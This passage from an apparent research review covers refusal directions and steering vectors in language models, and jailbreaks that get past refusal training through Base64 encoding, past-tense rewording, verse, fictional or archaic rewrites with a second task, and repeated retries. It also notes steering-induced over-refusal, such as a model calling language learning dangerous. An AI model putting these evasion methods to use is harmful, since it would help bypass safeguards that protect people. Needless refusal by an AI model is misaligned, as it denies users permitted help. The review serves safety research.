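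Rewriting the training prompts did not solve the problem. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven prompt formats, some with added instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format was clearly better. This suggests reliability depends more on how the model represents a behaviour than on how the developer phrases the examples. But all seven formats used the same underlying questions, so the comparison does not show whether adding atypical questions would help.

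These results come from one older model, but the predictors also worked in newer ones. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 datasets, seven of them about safety. The best predictor was the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. It correlated with steerability at between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known true direction, and found that the ratio was high when the steering vector was close to that direction. Like Braun's measures, the ratio predicts which behaviours a developer can steer on average, but it doesn't predict which inputs will move the wrong way.

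### Different ways to fail

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) sorted individual failures by cause. The tasks were simple completions with one correct word, such as the next month in a list, and steering failed if the target word did not become the model's most likely answer. Billa took five measurements of each failed input and automatically grouped inputs with similar measurements. The table gives the range of each failure type's share across three kinds of task.

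| Type of failure | Share of failures | What the activations showed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | They pointed against the steering vector |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | They resembled those of successful inputs |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | They were far from the average, and small changes had large effects |
| Low engagement | About 10% | They had little of the concept, and small changes had little effect |

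An input whose activation points against the vector is not necessarily anti-steerable. Suppose the model gives the target answer when an activation's position along the vector is above 1, and steering adds 2. An input that starts at −0.5 reaches 1.5 and succeeds, while one that starts at −3 reaches only −1 and fails. Steering moves both in the right direction, so neither is anti-steerable.

Billa attributes these failures to a lack of knowledge, arguing that the model does not represent the concept for those inputs. That is plausible for factual questions, but even with a negative position along one direction, the model may represent the concept along another, as it did for the atypical group in the two-group example. This matters for harmful requests because a model that represents the harm differently may still be able to give a harmful answer.

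Billa also found that developers can't always steer a concept they can detect. Linear probes identified the target answers with more than 93 percent accuracy at every layer of one model, including layers where steering had no effect. A better way to predict the effect of steering was to apply the model's final output step to activations in earlier layers and check whether they already favored the right word. Across 24 pairs of opposing concepts, the rank correlation between this measure and the effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Gemma-2-2B, steering raised the probability of the target word by up to 20 percentage points for "Europe" or "Asia", but by only 0.1 points for "dangerous" or "safe".

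Few of these studies scored their test inputs by typicality, so the link between failed steering and atypical instances is partly an inference. Tan et al. and Braun drew their training and test questions from the same collections, and when a third of a collection moves the wrong way, many of those inputs must be ordinary. Billa's chaotic failures are the most direct evidence of a link, because an activation far from the average is atypical for the model, but they were a minority of the failures. A direct test would score every input with something like the typicality ratio and check whether steering has less effect on less typical inputs.

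*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) offers another explanation for wrong-way effects. A steering vector contains small components along directions to which the model's output is extremely sensitive, and this sensitivity varies erratically between inputs. In the approximation above, g(x) is large along these directions and its sign is hard to predict. The paper proposes subtracting those components, which barely changes the vector's length or direction. This might reduce erratic effects on unusual inputs, but it would not add a direction that the calibration examples did not reveal.

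### Is there one refusal direction?

Refusal might seem to be an exception. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions in a range of chat models. Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing its direction from their activations mostly stopped them from refusing 100 harmful ones. They concluded that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

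If so, a vector computed from blunt, typical requests could make a model refuse any request, however unusual. But the experiments do not show that every harmful request activates the vector's direction on its own. A model might comply with a harmful request in verse because the request barely activates that direction, even though adding the vector would make the model refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, points out that the original demonstration used English.

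Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for whole cones, which contain every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

The vectors b₁ to b_N are at right angles to one another, and the cone has N dimensions. Every direction in the cone should make refusal more likely when added and less likely when removed. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the directions in a cone had only a weak effect, but this increase was slower in larger models.

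Two directions at right angles can still influence each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions whose strength in the activations doesn't change when one of the others is removed. They found several, and each affected refusal. Intervening on several at once had a larger effect than intervening on one, which suggests that the directions control partly separate mechanisms.

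Having several independent mechanisms could help with atypical harms, because a request that does not activate one might still activate another. It could also hurt, because a difference in means gives the developer only one direction, which may provide little information about the others. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that adding text to a harmful request could weaken the activation along one of the independent directions, so unusual input can affect these mechanisms. They did not test which directions respond to which kinds of harm. They also used the difference in means to create the responses for their search, which may have limited how different the directions could be.

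### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others concerned questions too incomplete to answer, tasks the model could not perform, or harmless requests it refused by mistake.

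In Gemma-2-9B, most of the cosines between these directions were between 0.4 and 0.6 (angles of about 53 to 66 degrees). The safety-related directions were closer to one another than to those for incomplete questions or impossible tasks. Each direction came from only 32 prompts per class, and Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors vary a lot when built from 30 examples or fewer, so sampling noise may have made the directions look more distinct than they are. But most of them shared the same harmless prompts, which would make them look more alike.

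Joad and colleagues then tested how broadly each direction worked by removing it and counting how many refusals in a mixed test set became answers. In Gemma, removing a direction fitted to one kind of refusal converted at most 14 percent of them, while removing a direction fitted to a mixture of all 11 kinds converted 81 percent. The other two models showed the same pattern less clearly. This suggests that a varied calibration set can produce a much more general direction, even when the method keeps only one average.

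But the size of the contrast is uncertain. Joad and colleagues write that refusals of several safety-related kinds collapsed when they removed the general safety direction, but their results table lists an effect of only 1.8 percent for that direction in Gemma. The 11 kinds of refusal also differ mainly in the reason for refusing. A blunt request for help with a crime and a blunt question about the model's body call for different refusals, but both may be typical of their kinds.

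Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a similar division between two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. One direction separated harmful requests from neutral questions, and another separated questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, from the same neutral questions. The two directions were about 75 degrees apart. Suppressing features associated with the harm direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 percent but left refusals of questions about the model at 100 percent. Suppressing features associated with the other direction reduced refusals of questions about the model to 35 percent and refusals of harmful requests only to 95 percent.

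An intervention fitted to one kind of refusal can therefore have almost no effect on another. But Khindkar and Povarova fitted each direction to 10 prompts per category and tested the suppression on 10 to 20. With so few examples and 3,584 numbers in each activation, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, so the angle between directions is weak evidence on its own. The separate effects on behaviour are more convincing, although that test was also small.

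### The same trade-off from different directions

The directions differ, but steering along them has much the same effect on how often a model refuses. Joad and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each set. Adding each of the 11 directions in turn made the model refuse more harmful prompts, but it also increased over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

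The six directions for harmful or otherwise inappropriate requests made Gemma refuse every prompt, harmful or harmless. Across the three models and 11 directions, the share of prompts handled correctly stayed between 47.5 and 53.5 percent, compared with 50 percent before steering. Joad and colleagues describe steering as a single control knob for refusal. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording, with some directions leading to warnings about harm and others to statements that the model is not human.

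Khindkar and Povarova saw the same effect on wording. When they added the harm direction to questions about the model itself, the model still refused most of them, but it used words about danger and harm about four times as often. In a related experiment, strengthening features associated with harm led the model to refuse to explain how to learn Spanish, saying that learning a language is potentially dangerous.

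Half of the harmful prompts in Joad and colleagues' test were ones that the unsteered model had answered, so steering did extend refusal to cases that the model's training had missed. But it was difficult to do this without also making the model refuse harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses when a request's refusal score is above 3. A typical harmful request scores 4, an atypical one scores 1, an innocent question with alarming words scores 2, and an ordinary question scores 0. To make the model refuse the atypical request, a developer has to add more than 2 to every score. The innocent question then scores above 4, so the model refuses it too. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order, and if all 11 directions raise the same score, they all give the same trade-off.

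The evidence that different directions act as a single control on refusal is weaker than the results at high steering strength suggest, because all directions will look alike once a model refuses nearly everything. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and reported the same general pattern, although refusal rose somewhat more gradually for some of the directions unrelated to safety.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that choosing a different direction can improve the trade-off. On XSTest, steering with their optimised directions led to more refusals of harmful requests than steering with the difference in means, at the same level of over-refusal. This is possible if a vector adds different amounts to the refusal score for different inputs, as it does when g(x) varies. A direction that raises the score more for harmful requests than for harmless ones can move a harmful request above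 a harmless one that used to score higher. It is unknown whether this would happen for atypical harmful requests, because the optimisation also used a sample of harmful prompts.

### Choosing a vector for each input

A developer could avoid some over-refusal by steering only when a detector flags a request as harmful. But atypical harmful requests that the detector misses would then receive no steering, so the shortcuts that cause errors in harmfulness probes would weaken the whole system.

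Another approach is to adapt the steering to the input, since a fixed strength can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to predict from a model's activations whether steering will succeed, before the model has written a full answer. A developer could use the prediction to send inputs on which steering may fail to another safeguard.

*IDEEA* (2026) groups the calibration activations into clusters and gives each cluster its own direction. It then chooses a direction for each new input based on that input's activation. It uses several directions because activations with the desired behaviour can form several clusters, and a fixed vector can line up with only one of them. In tests of truthfulness, ordinary steering often made models refuse to answer. One version of the method reduced refusals from 31 to 8 percent without making the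 answers less truthful.

In the two-group example, this approach could give the atypical group its own direction. But clustering can find only groups in the calibration set, and a group with very few examples may not form a cluster. If the calibration set contains no harmful requests in verse, the method will treat a request in verse like the nearest kind of request in the set.

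## Does refusal training hold when a harmful request is unusually phrased?

Refusal training often works on new wordings, but some unusual styles defeat it in many models. In tests on models released in 2024 and 2025, paraphrasing or translating harmful requests hardly changed the average share that received unsafe answers, but rewriting them as poems raised it about fivefold. Style probably explains only part of this increase, because the poems also replaced alarming words. Later tests reached even higher rates by adding a second task.

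### What a model can read and what it learns to refuse

A language model learns from a large, varied body of text, then from a much smaller set of safety examples. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that the model can therefore follow requests in many forms its safety training never covered, and may answer harmful requests in those forms instead of refusing. They called this mismatched generalisation.

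Wei and colleagues' clearest example used Base64, a standard way to encode text as letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 had probably learned to read it in pretraining, but its safety training is unlikely to have included requests written that way. They adapted 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3 percent of the prompts when they were written in plain English and 34 percent when they were written in Base64 and asked for answers in Base64. For Claude v1.3, the figures were 0 and 38 percent. Encoding only the prompts had much less effect (9 percent for GPT-4 and none for Claude), so the unusual form of the answer mattered too.

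The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3 percent of the encoded prompts, but not because it had better safety training. In 91 percent of cases, its response was off-topic or showed that it had not understood. An unsafe answer requires both understanding and a failure to refuse:

attack success rate = share of requests understood × share of understood requests not refused

A new model can be more vulnerable to encoded requests than its predecessor even if it is better at refusing the ones it understands. Suppose the older model understands 10 percent of encoded requests and refuses 20 percent of those. The attack success rate is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percent. If the new model understands 90 percent and refuses 60 percent of those, the rate is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 percent. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself. They call for "safety-capability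 parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot read Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

### When refusing conflicts with another aim

A harmful request can also get past refusal training in ordinary words. Developers train a model to follow instructions, continue text plausibly, and avoid harm, and a user can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives. In one of their tests, GPT-4 answered 22 percent of the harmful prompts when told to begin with a phrase of cheerful agreement, compared with 6 percent when told to begin with "Hello!". A refusal rarely follows a phrase of agreement in ordinary text, so the model tends to answer.

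A test for mismatched generalisation should change only how a request is expressed. If the new prompt also gives the model a competing instruction, either change could explain a high attack success rate. Attackers have no reason to separate the two, and the most effective prompt that Wei and colleagues tested on GPT-4 combined Base64 with several competing instructions. It worked on 94 percent of the requests with GPT-4 and 81 percent with Claude v1.3. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

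Training against one kind of attack did not protect Claude v1.3 from the others. It refused every role-play attack in the test, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but it still complied with each of the 32 harmful requests under at least one of the other attacks.

### The past tense

Putting a harmful request in the past tense, a much milder change than encoding it in Base64, can be enough to escape refusal. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did these things in the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt received an unsafe answer. The success rate rose from 1 percent for direct requests to 88 percent for past-tense ones on GPT-4o, from 0 to 53 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0 to 27 percent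 on Llama-3 8B.

Changing the tense is a small change in wording that had a very large effect, but the figure of 88 percent overstates it because it allows for 20 attempts. With a single attempt, the success rate for GPT-4o was 57 percent. GPT-4 judged the answers for both figures. When Llama-3 70B judged the same 20 attempts, the rate was 65 percent.

Rewriting requests in the past tense did not work on all of them. GPT-4o never gave an unsafe answer to 12 percent of the requests, even after 20 attempts at each. If every request had a 57 percent chance of success on each attempt, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once. For most models, the attack worked nearly every time on requests about hacking and fraud, and less often on those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more words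 that reveal the harmful topic, and that these words remain when the request is put in the past tense.

Rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past also changes its meaning slightly, and a general historical answer may harm nobody. When the researchers tried the attack on OpenAI's o1 models, they noticed that many answers the judges had counted as unsafe were generic and of little use to an attacker, so some of the successes are borderline cases.

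Rephrasing requests in the future tense was less effective than using the past tense, with a success rate of 61 percent for GPT-4o and 5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may include more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The first explanation would be mismatched generalisation, but under the second, the model has learned an often reasonable distinction and applies it too widely.

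The gap was easy to close with fine-tuning. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, along with ordinary conversations. When refusals made up 5 percent of this mixture, attack success on past-tense versions of the other 50 requests, which were not in the fine-tuning data, fell from 74 percent to zero. However, refusals of harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3 to 22 percent.

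That does not show whether the repair would extend to another unusual form. *CHASE* (2026) found that training a model against rewrites discovered by an attacking model gave broader protection than training against fixed templates, which suggests that the variety of forms matters. Past-tense requests also remained a problem for some later models. Chronist's *Key Findings from Anthropic × OpenAI Joint Safety Evaluation*, a summary of tests that the two companies ran on each other's models, reports that Claude models struggled with them, although scoring errors affected the results.

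### Harmful requests in verse

Wei and colleagues had already tried a simple poem-based attack, which worked on 12 percent of their prompts in both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested verse on a much larger scale, with 25 models from nine developers.

The first test used 20 poems written by hand in English and Italian. Each poem describes a short scene in metaphors and ends with an explicit instruction. The subjects are weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. On average, models gave unsafe answers to 62 percent of the poems, with rates ranging from zero for GPT-5 nano to 100 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

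The paper gives no results for the same 20 requests in prose, so the 62 percent does not show how much the verse raised the rate of unsafe answers. The difference could be small for some models. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, a 2026 paper from the same laboratory, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues compared 20 poems with matching prose requests on the same four subjects. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions.

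A second experiment tested harmful prompts both in their original form and as poems, a comparison the first lacked. Bisconti and colleagues took 1,200 prompts in 12 categories from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn them into verse. Averaged over all 25 models, the attack success rate was 8.1 percent for the original prompts and 43.1 percent for the poems. The table gives the rates for some of the models.

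| Model | Handwritten poems | Benchmark prompts in prose | Benchmark prompts in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 95% | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-max | 90% | 2.9% | 55.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
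| All 25 models | 62% | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the increase as up to 18 times, while its introduction says up to three times. The larger figure comes from one model, Qwen3-max, whose rate was unusually low in prose. The smaller figure is too low, since the overall increase was 5.3 times and the increases for individual developers ranged from 2.5 times for Anthropic to 9.8 times for Qwen. "Universal" in the title is also too strong, because verse made Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly safer and hardly affected GPT-5 nano.

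For most models, however, the effect was large across subjects. The rate rose in all 12 categories, by between 25 percentage points for sexual content and 45 for privacy. Sexual content was also among the subjects for which putting requests in the past tense was less effective. This may be because models rely on explicit vocabulary to recognise such requests and a rewrite seldom removes all of it.

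Within the GPT-5 family, the smaller models gave fewer unsafe answers to the poems: 1.5 percent for nano, 3.7 percent for mini and 6.1 percent for the full model. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to work out what a poem is asking, or may refuse whenever they are unsure. Either would fit the pattern for Base64, where a model that understands less of a request has less to refuse. But size did not reliably predict the rate of unsafe answers across families. The three Gemini models differed by only two percentage points, and among the Claude models the middle-sized Sonnet had the highest rate.

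### Was the style the only difference?

Bisconti and colleagues describe the conversion as a change of style that keeps the original request intact. Sorokoletova and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 to convert the same benchmark, but their published instruction covers more than style. They instructed the model to mask the original request, bring out the harm in it, ask for practical guidance, and have the poem request an answer without rhymes. If Bisconti and colleagues used a similar instruction, some of their poems may have asked for practical help where the original prompt did not. A model could then give more unsafe answers because the request was more demanding.

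The poems in the later study were also 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts on average. A fairer comparison would include a third version of each request, written in prose, as long as the poem, and under the same instruction to mask the request and ask for guidance. If that version worked as well as the poem, verse itself would not be the cause.

The scoring may also contain errors. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. An answer could count as unsafe if it willingly engaged with a harmful request, even without usable instructions. All three judges were among the 25 models tested, and one, DeepSeek-R1, had written the poems. Bisconti and colleagues report that human annotators checked 600 answers and agreed strongly with the judges, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 8 to 43 percent. But these answers were a sample, and the exact rates are less certain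 than the direction of the change.

### Adding a second task

The same laboratory then hid harmful requests inside a different task instead of changing their style. For *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 science-fiction stories with harmful instructions in the plot. They asked models to analyse each story with a method from the study of folktales, which required spelling out what the hero learned and did. Across 26 models, 71.3 percent of the answers were unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to about a third of the stories, compared with only 10 percent of the handwritten poems.

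Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, turned this approach into a larger test of 31 models. They started again from AILuminate prompts and had the model DeepSeek-v3.2 rewrite them by five methods. Each combines an unusual kind of text with a task for the model:

- a science-fiction story, with a request to analyse its plot
- administrative jargon, with a request to translate it into clear language
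- a text with the harmful request in scattered fragments, with a request to reconstruct its meaning
- a theological dispute in archaic language, with a request to settle it and write a modern protocol
- a rambling memoir, with a request to work out what its author will do next, and how

Models gave unsafe answers to 3.84 percent of the original prompts. For the rewritten prompts, the rate ranged from 36.8 percent for those written as memoirs to 64.7 percent for those written as theological disputes. Anthropic's models had the lowest average rate on the rewritten prompts, 16.73 percent. OpenAI's and Qwen's models averaged around 42 percent, and those of several other developers averaged above 65 percent.

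Galisai and colleagues conclude that current safety training generalises poorly across styles. Their results show that whether a model refuses direct requests is a poor guide to how it will respond to these rewrites. They cannot show that style is the reason, because the benchmark, as Galisai and colleagues explain, uses both mismatched generalisation and competing objectives. For example, a request to settle a theological dispute gives the model a task that looks legitimate, and completing it produces the harmful answer.

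Separating the effect of style from the effect of a second task would take four versions of every request: plain, in an unusual style, in plain language with a second task, and with both changes. If archaic language alone raised attack success from 4 to 50 percent, style would be the main problem. If it raised the rate only to 10 percent and the second task alone raised it to 50, adding more styles to the training data would leave most of the problem unsolved. The benchmark contains only the plain version and the version with both changes.

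A comparison with the poetry study hints that the second task matters. OpenAI's models gave unsafe answers to 8.7 percent of the benchmark prompts in verse but to about 42 percent of the humanities rewrites. For Anthropic's models, the rates were 5.2 and 16.7 percent. However, the two studies tested different sets of models and did not use exactly the same prompts, and one style may be more confusing than another. Language models again acted as judges, including the one that had written the prompts. Judging whether a "protocol" at the end of a theological argument would help anyone cause harm is also harder than judging whether a model has refused.

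### Which features of a poem matter?

Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to find out which features of verse make it effective at getting unsafe answers. Their one test model, Qwen3-14B, gave unsafe answers to 10.44 percent of the benchmark prompts in prose and 46.92 percent in verse. For 30 pairs of prompts, they removed one poetic feature at a time from the poems, such as alliteration, word order, rhyme, metre, stanzas or imagery, and added it to the matching prose. If a feature were responsible, removing it should lead the model to refuse, and adding it should lead the model to answer.

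No single feature had much effect; changing one reversed the outcome in about 16 percent of cases on average, in either direction. Removing the rhyme led the model to refuse 5 of 30 poems it had answered, and adding rhyme led it to answer 7 of 30 prose requests it had refused. But in all seven of those requests, the writers had replaced an alarming word with a milder one to make the lines rhyme, and the researchers concluded that this substitution had changed the outcome.

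They then tested vocabulary directly by moving the alarming words from the prose versions into the poems. This changed the model's behaviour, while exchanging fairly neutral words made no consistent difference. The result fits shortcut learning, in which a model comes to rely on words that are common in typical harmful requests. Poems may get past refusal training more because metaphor lets the writer avoid those words than because of the poetic form itself.

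Thirty pairs are too few to rank the features. Almost any edit will change the outcome for some requests, so the test needed another control, the reversal rate for edits unrelated to poetry. Without it, a reversal rate of 16 percent means little. Vocabulary also cannot be the whole explanation. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that several irregularities have to accumulate, and in one of their examples the model kept giving unsafe answers until they had removed nearly all the poetic features.

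Sorokoletova and colleagues tested whether the model misreads requests in verse because it fails to recognise the form. They recorded the model's attention, which measures how much each part of the prompt contributes to the next word, while it wrote the first 50 tokens of its answer. They then condensed the records into 72 numbers per prompt and trained linear probes on them. One probe distinguished verse from prose with 98.5 percent accuracy. Probes trained to predict whether the answer would be unsafe were right only about two thirds of the time, for both poems and prose. The researchers conclude that the model recognises verse but does not connect it with harmful content.

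The first half of that conclusion is less certain than the accuracy suggests. The model divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens in a prompt, so each token gets less on average when the prompt is longer. A total of 1 spread evenly over 50 tokens gives each 0.02, but over 165 tokens it gives each about 0.006. Since the poems were 3.3 times as long and the 72 numbers were averages per token, the probe may have partly detected length.

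The second half also needs qualifying, because the weaker probes predicted whether the model would give an unsafe answer, not whether the request was harmful. Cao and colleagues had found that a model's activations can clearly indicate that a request is harmful even when the model answers it. Qwen3-14B may likewise have represented the poems' harmfulness somewhere other than in its attention. To find out, researchers would have to train a harmfulness probe on prose and test it on the activations for poems.

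### Milder changes of wording

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that a plain paraphrase does not, on average, weaken refusal training, which suggests that the training does not depend on exact wording. They gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They prepared every version in advance, so that all the models received the same text, and checked whether each still asked for the same thing.

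Averaged over the models, between 8 and 13 percent of answers to each form of the request were unsafe. Only six of the 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the original showed a statistically reliable difference, and in five of those the model gave fewer unsafe answers to the reworded form. The exception was GPT-4o mini, whose rate of unsafe answers rose from 7.6 percent in English to 13.5 percent in Chinese.

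The average rate of unsafe answers stayed steady across wordings, even though the results for individual requests changed. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer to the original wording, to the wording that drew the most unsafe answers overall, and to at least one of the five wordings.

| Model | Original wording | Most effective single wording | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
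| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Depending on the model, 5 to 13 percent of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe answer in at least one of the others. Chance variation does not explain this. When Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models, with randomness set to the minimum, no safe answer became unsafe. A change of meaning does not explain it either, since leaving out versions that no longer asked for the same thing reduced the last figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 27.8 to 25.9 percent.

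The same rewordings made the models refuse 6 to 18 percent of the harmless questions they had originally answered. We would expect changes in both directions if a small edit moves a request slightly towards or away from the point at which the model refuses. Suppose, as in the example about steering, that a model refuses requests with a refusal score above 3. If a paraphrase changes scores by up to 0.2 either way, it can change the model's decision only on requests that scored between 2.8 and 3.2, and the changes largely cancel out. But if rewriting requests as verse lowers every score by 1.5, the model will answer all the requests that originally scored between 3 and 4.5.

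On this account, the poetry results do not conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues. Back-translating a request or putting it in Chinese would leave most alarming words recognisable, and Chinese is common in training data, so these versions are only mildly atypical. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of the four rewordings raised the rate above the original 14.9 percent, while verse raised it from 10.2 to 66.7 percent in the poetry study.

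The past-tense results are harder to reconcile with those for indirect questions. The two kinds of rephrasing are similar, yet GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to only 6.2 percent of the indirect questions, compared with 57 percent of the past-tense ones on a single attempt. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o between the two studies, which also measured unsafe answers differently. Zhou and colleagues counted only answers with usable harmful content and cut every answer off at 256 tokens, which may have hidden some harmful content. About 18 percent of their indirect questions also no longer asked for the same thing as the original request. Part of the earlier past-tense effect may therefore have come from a judge that labeled answers unsafe more readily, but the two studies differ too much to estimate how much.

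### Models from late 2026

Developers have since replaced the models behind the newest of these results, and refusal training has improved. In *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports testing Astra on a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that other models had written to get past refusal training. Half came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra refused most of the prompts, and it did better than earlier models against new attackers that could adapt over several turns. OpenAI ran these tests without the separate filters it uses in its products, so the results reflect the model's own training.

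Testing with an unfamiliar attacker directly checks whether a repair extends beyond the attacks in the training data. The past-tense study did not include such a check. But two attacking models may produce similar prompts, particularly if both look for weaknesses in the same older models. OpenAI describes the prompts by subject and source, not by style, so the results do not show how Astra would respond to verse or archaic prose.

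In *path to astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI notes that attackers wrote the fixed set of prompts in the system card specifically to defeat its earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. If the cybersecurity tests used similar prompts, the gap partly reflects how OpenAI chose them. A new set of unusual wordings, written without reference to any model's known weaknesses, could show a smaller improvement.

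Anthropic relies partly on separate classifiers that block harmful exchanges. In a late-2026 system card, Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, and says it set the classifiers to block some harmless uses as a precaution. A classifier can catch a harmful answer even when the request was in verse, because usable instructions have to appear in some readable form. If the user also asks for the answer in an unusual form, as in the Base64 attack, the classifier has to generalise to that form, just as the model does.

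## Do adversaries exploit atypical instances in practice?

Adversaries do exploit atypical instances, and the clearest cases involve image generators. People have used lesser-known names, misspellings and descriptions to get pictures that a service blocks when they are requested plainly. The misuse of language models that companies have reported relies more on false pretexts and on splitting harmful work into harmless-looking requests.

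Laboratory results, such as those for poems and theological disputes, show that unusual forms can get past a safeguard, but not that people use them in practice or cause harm with them that plain requests would not have caused.

### Choosing the weakest form

In ordinary use, the overall attack success rate is an average over all forms of request, weighted by how common each form is:

average attack success rate = Σ_k f_k p_k

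Here f_k is the share of harmful requests that take form k, and p_k is the attack success rate for that form. Suppose 99 percent of harmful requests are plain and succeed 0.1 percent of the time, while 1 percent take an unusual form and succeed 5 percent of the time. The average success rate is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 5, or about 0.15 percent. An adversary who knows about the unusual form can use it every time and succeed 5 percent of the time, about 34 times the average.

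The adversary can also try again. If tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With 20 plain requests, it would be only 2 percent.

However, tries are seldom independent. A model may answer some requests nearly every time and others never. In the extreme case, 5 percent of the requests in the unusual form always succeed and the rest always fail, so 20 tries at one request are no better than one. In the past-tense experiments, some requests failed on GPT-4o at every attempt.

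Dependence between attempts can also help the adversary, who learns from each result. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, a China-linked user told Google's Gemini model that they were taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition. Gemini then helped, so the user opened later requests with the same story and got advice on phishing and breaking into systems.

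After users of its Designer image tool made sexual pictures of celebrities, Microsoft warned that people who made repeated attempts could lose access, as reported in 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. Organised groups can cope with losing access more easily, because some of them register new accounts automatically, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

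Retrying also helps only people who can recognise a success. Anyone can see whether a picture shows the celebrity they wanted, but a novice may not be able to tell correct instructions for making a poison from wrong ones. This may be one reason the clearest cases involve images.

### Searching once and reusing the result

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a rival AI laboratory searched for ways to extract the reasoning that Anthropic's Claude models write before they answer, so it could train its own model on that reasoning. The laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger operation.

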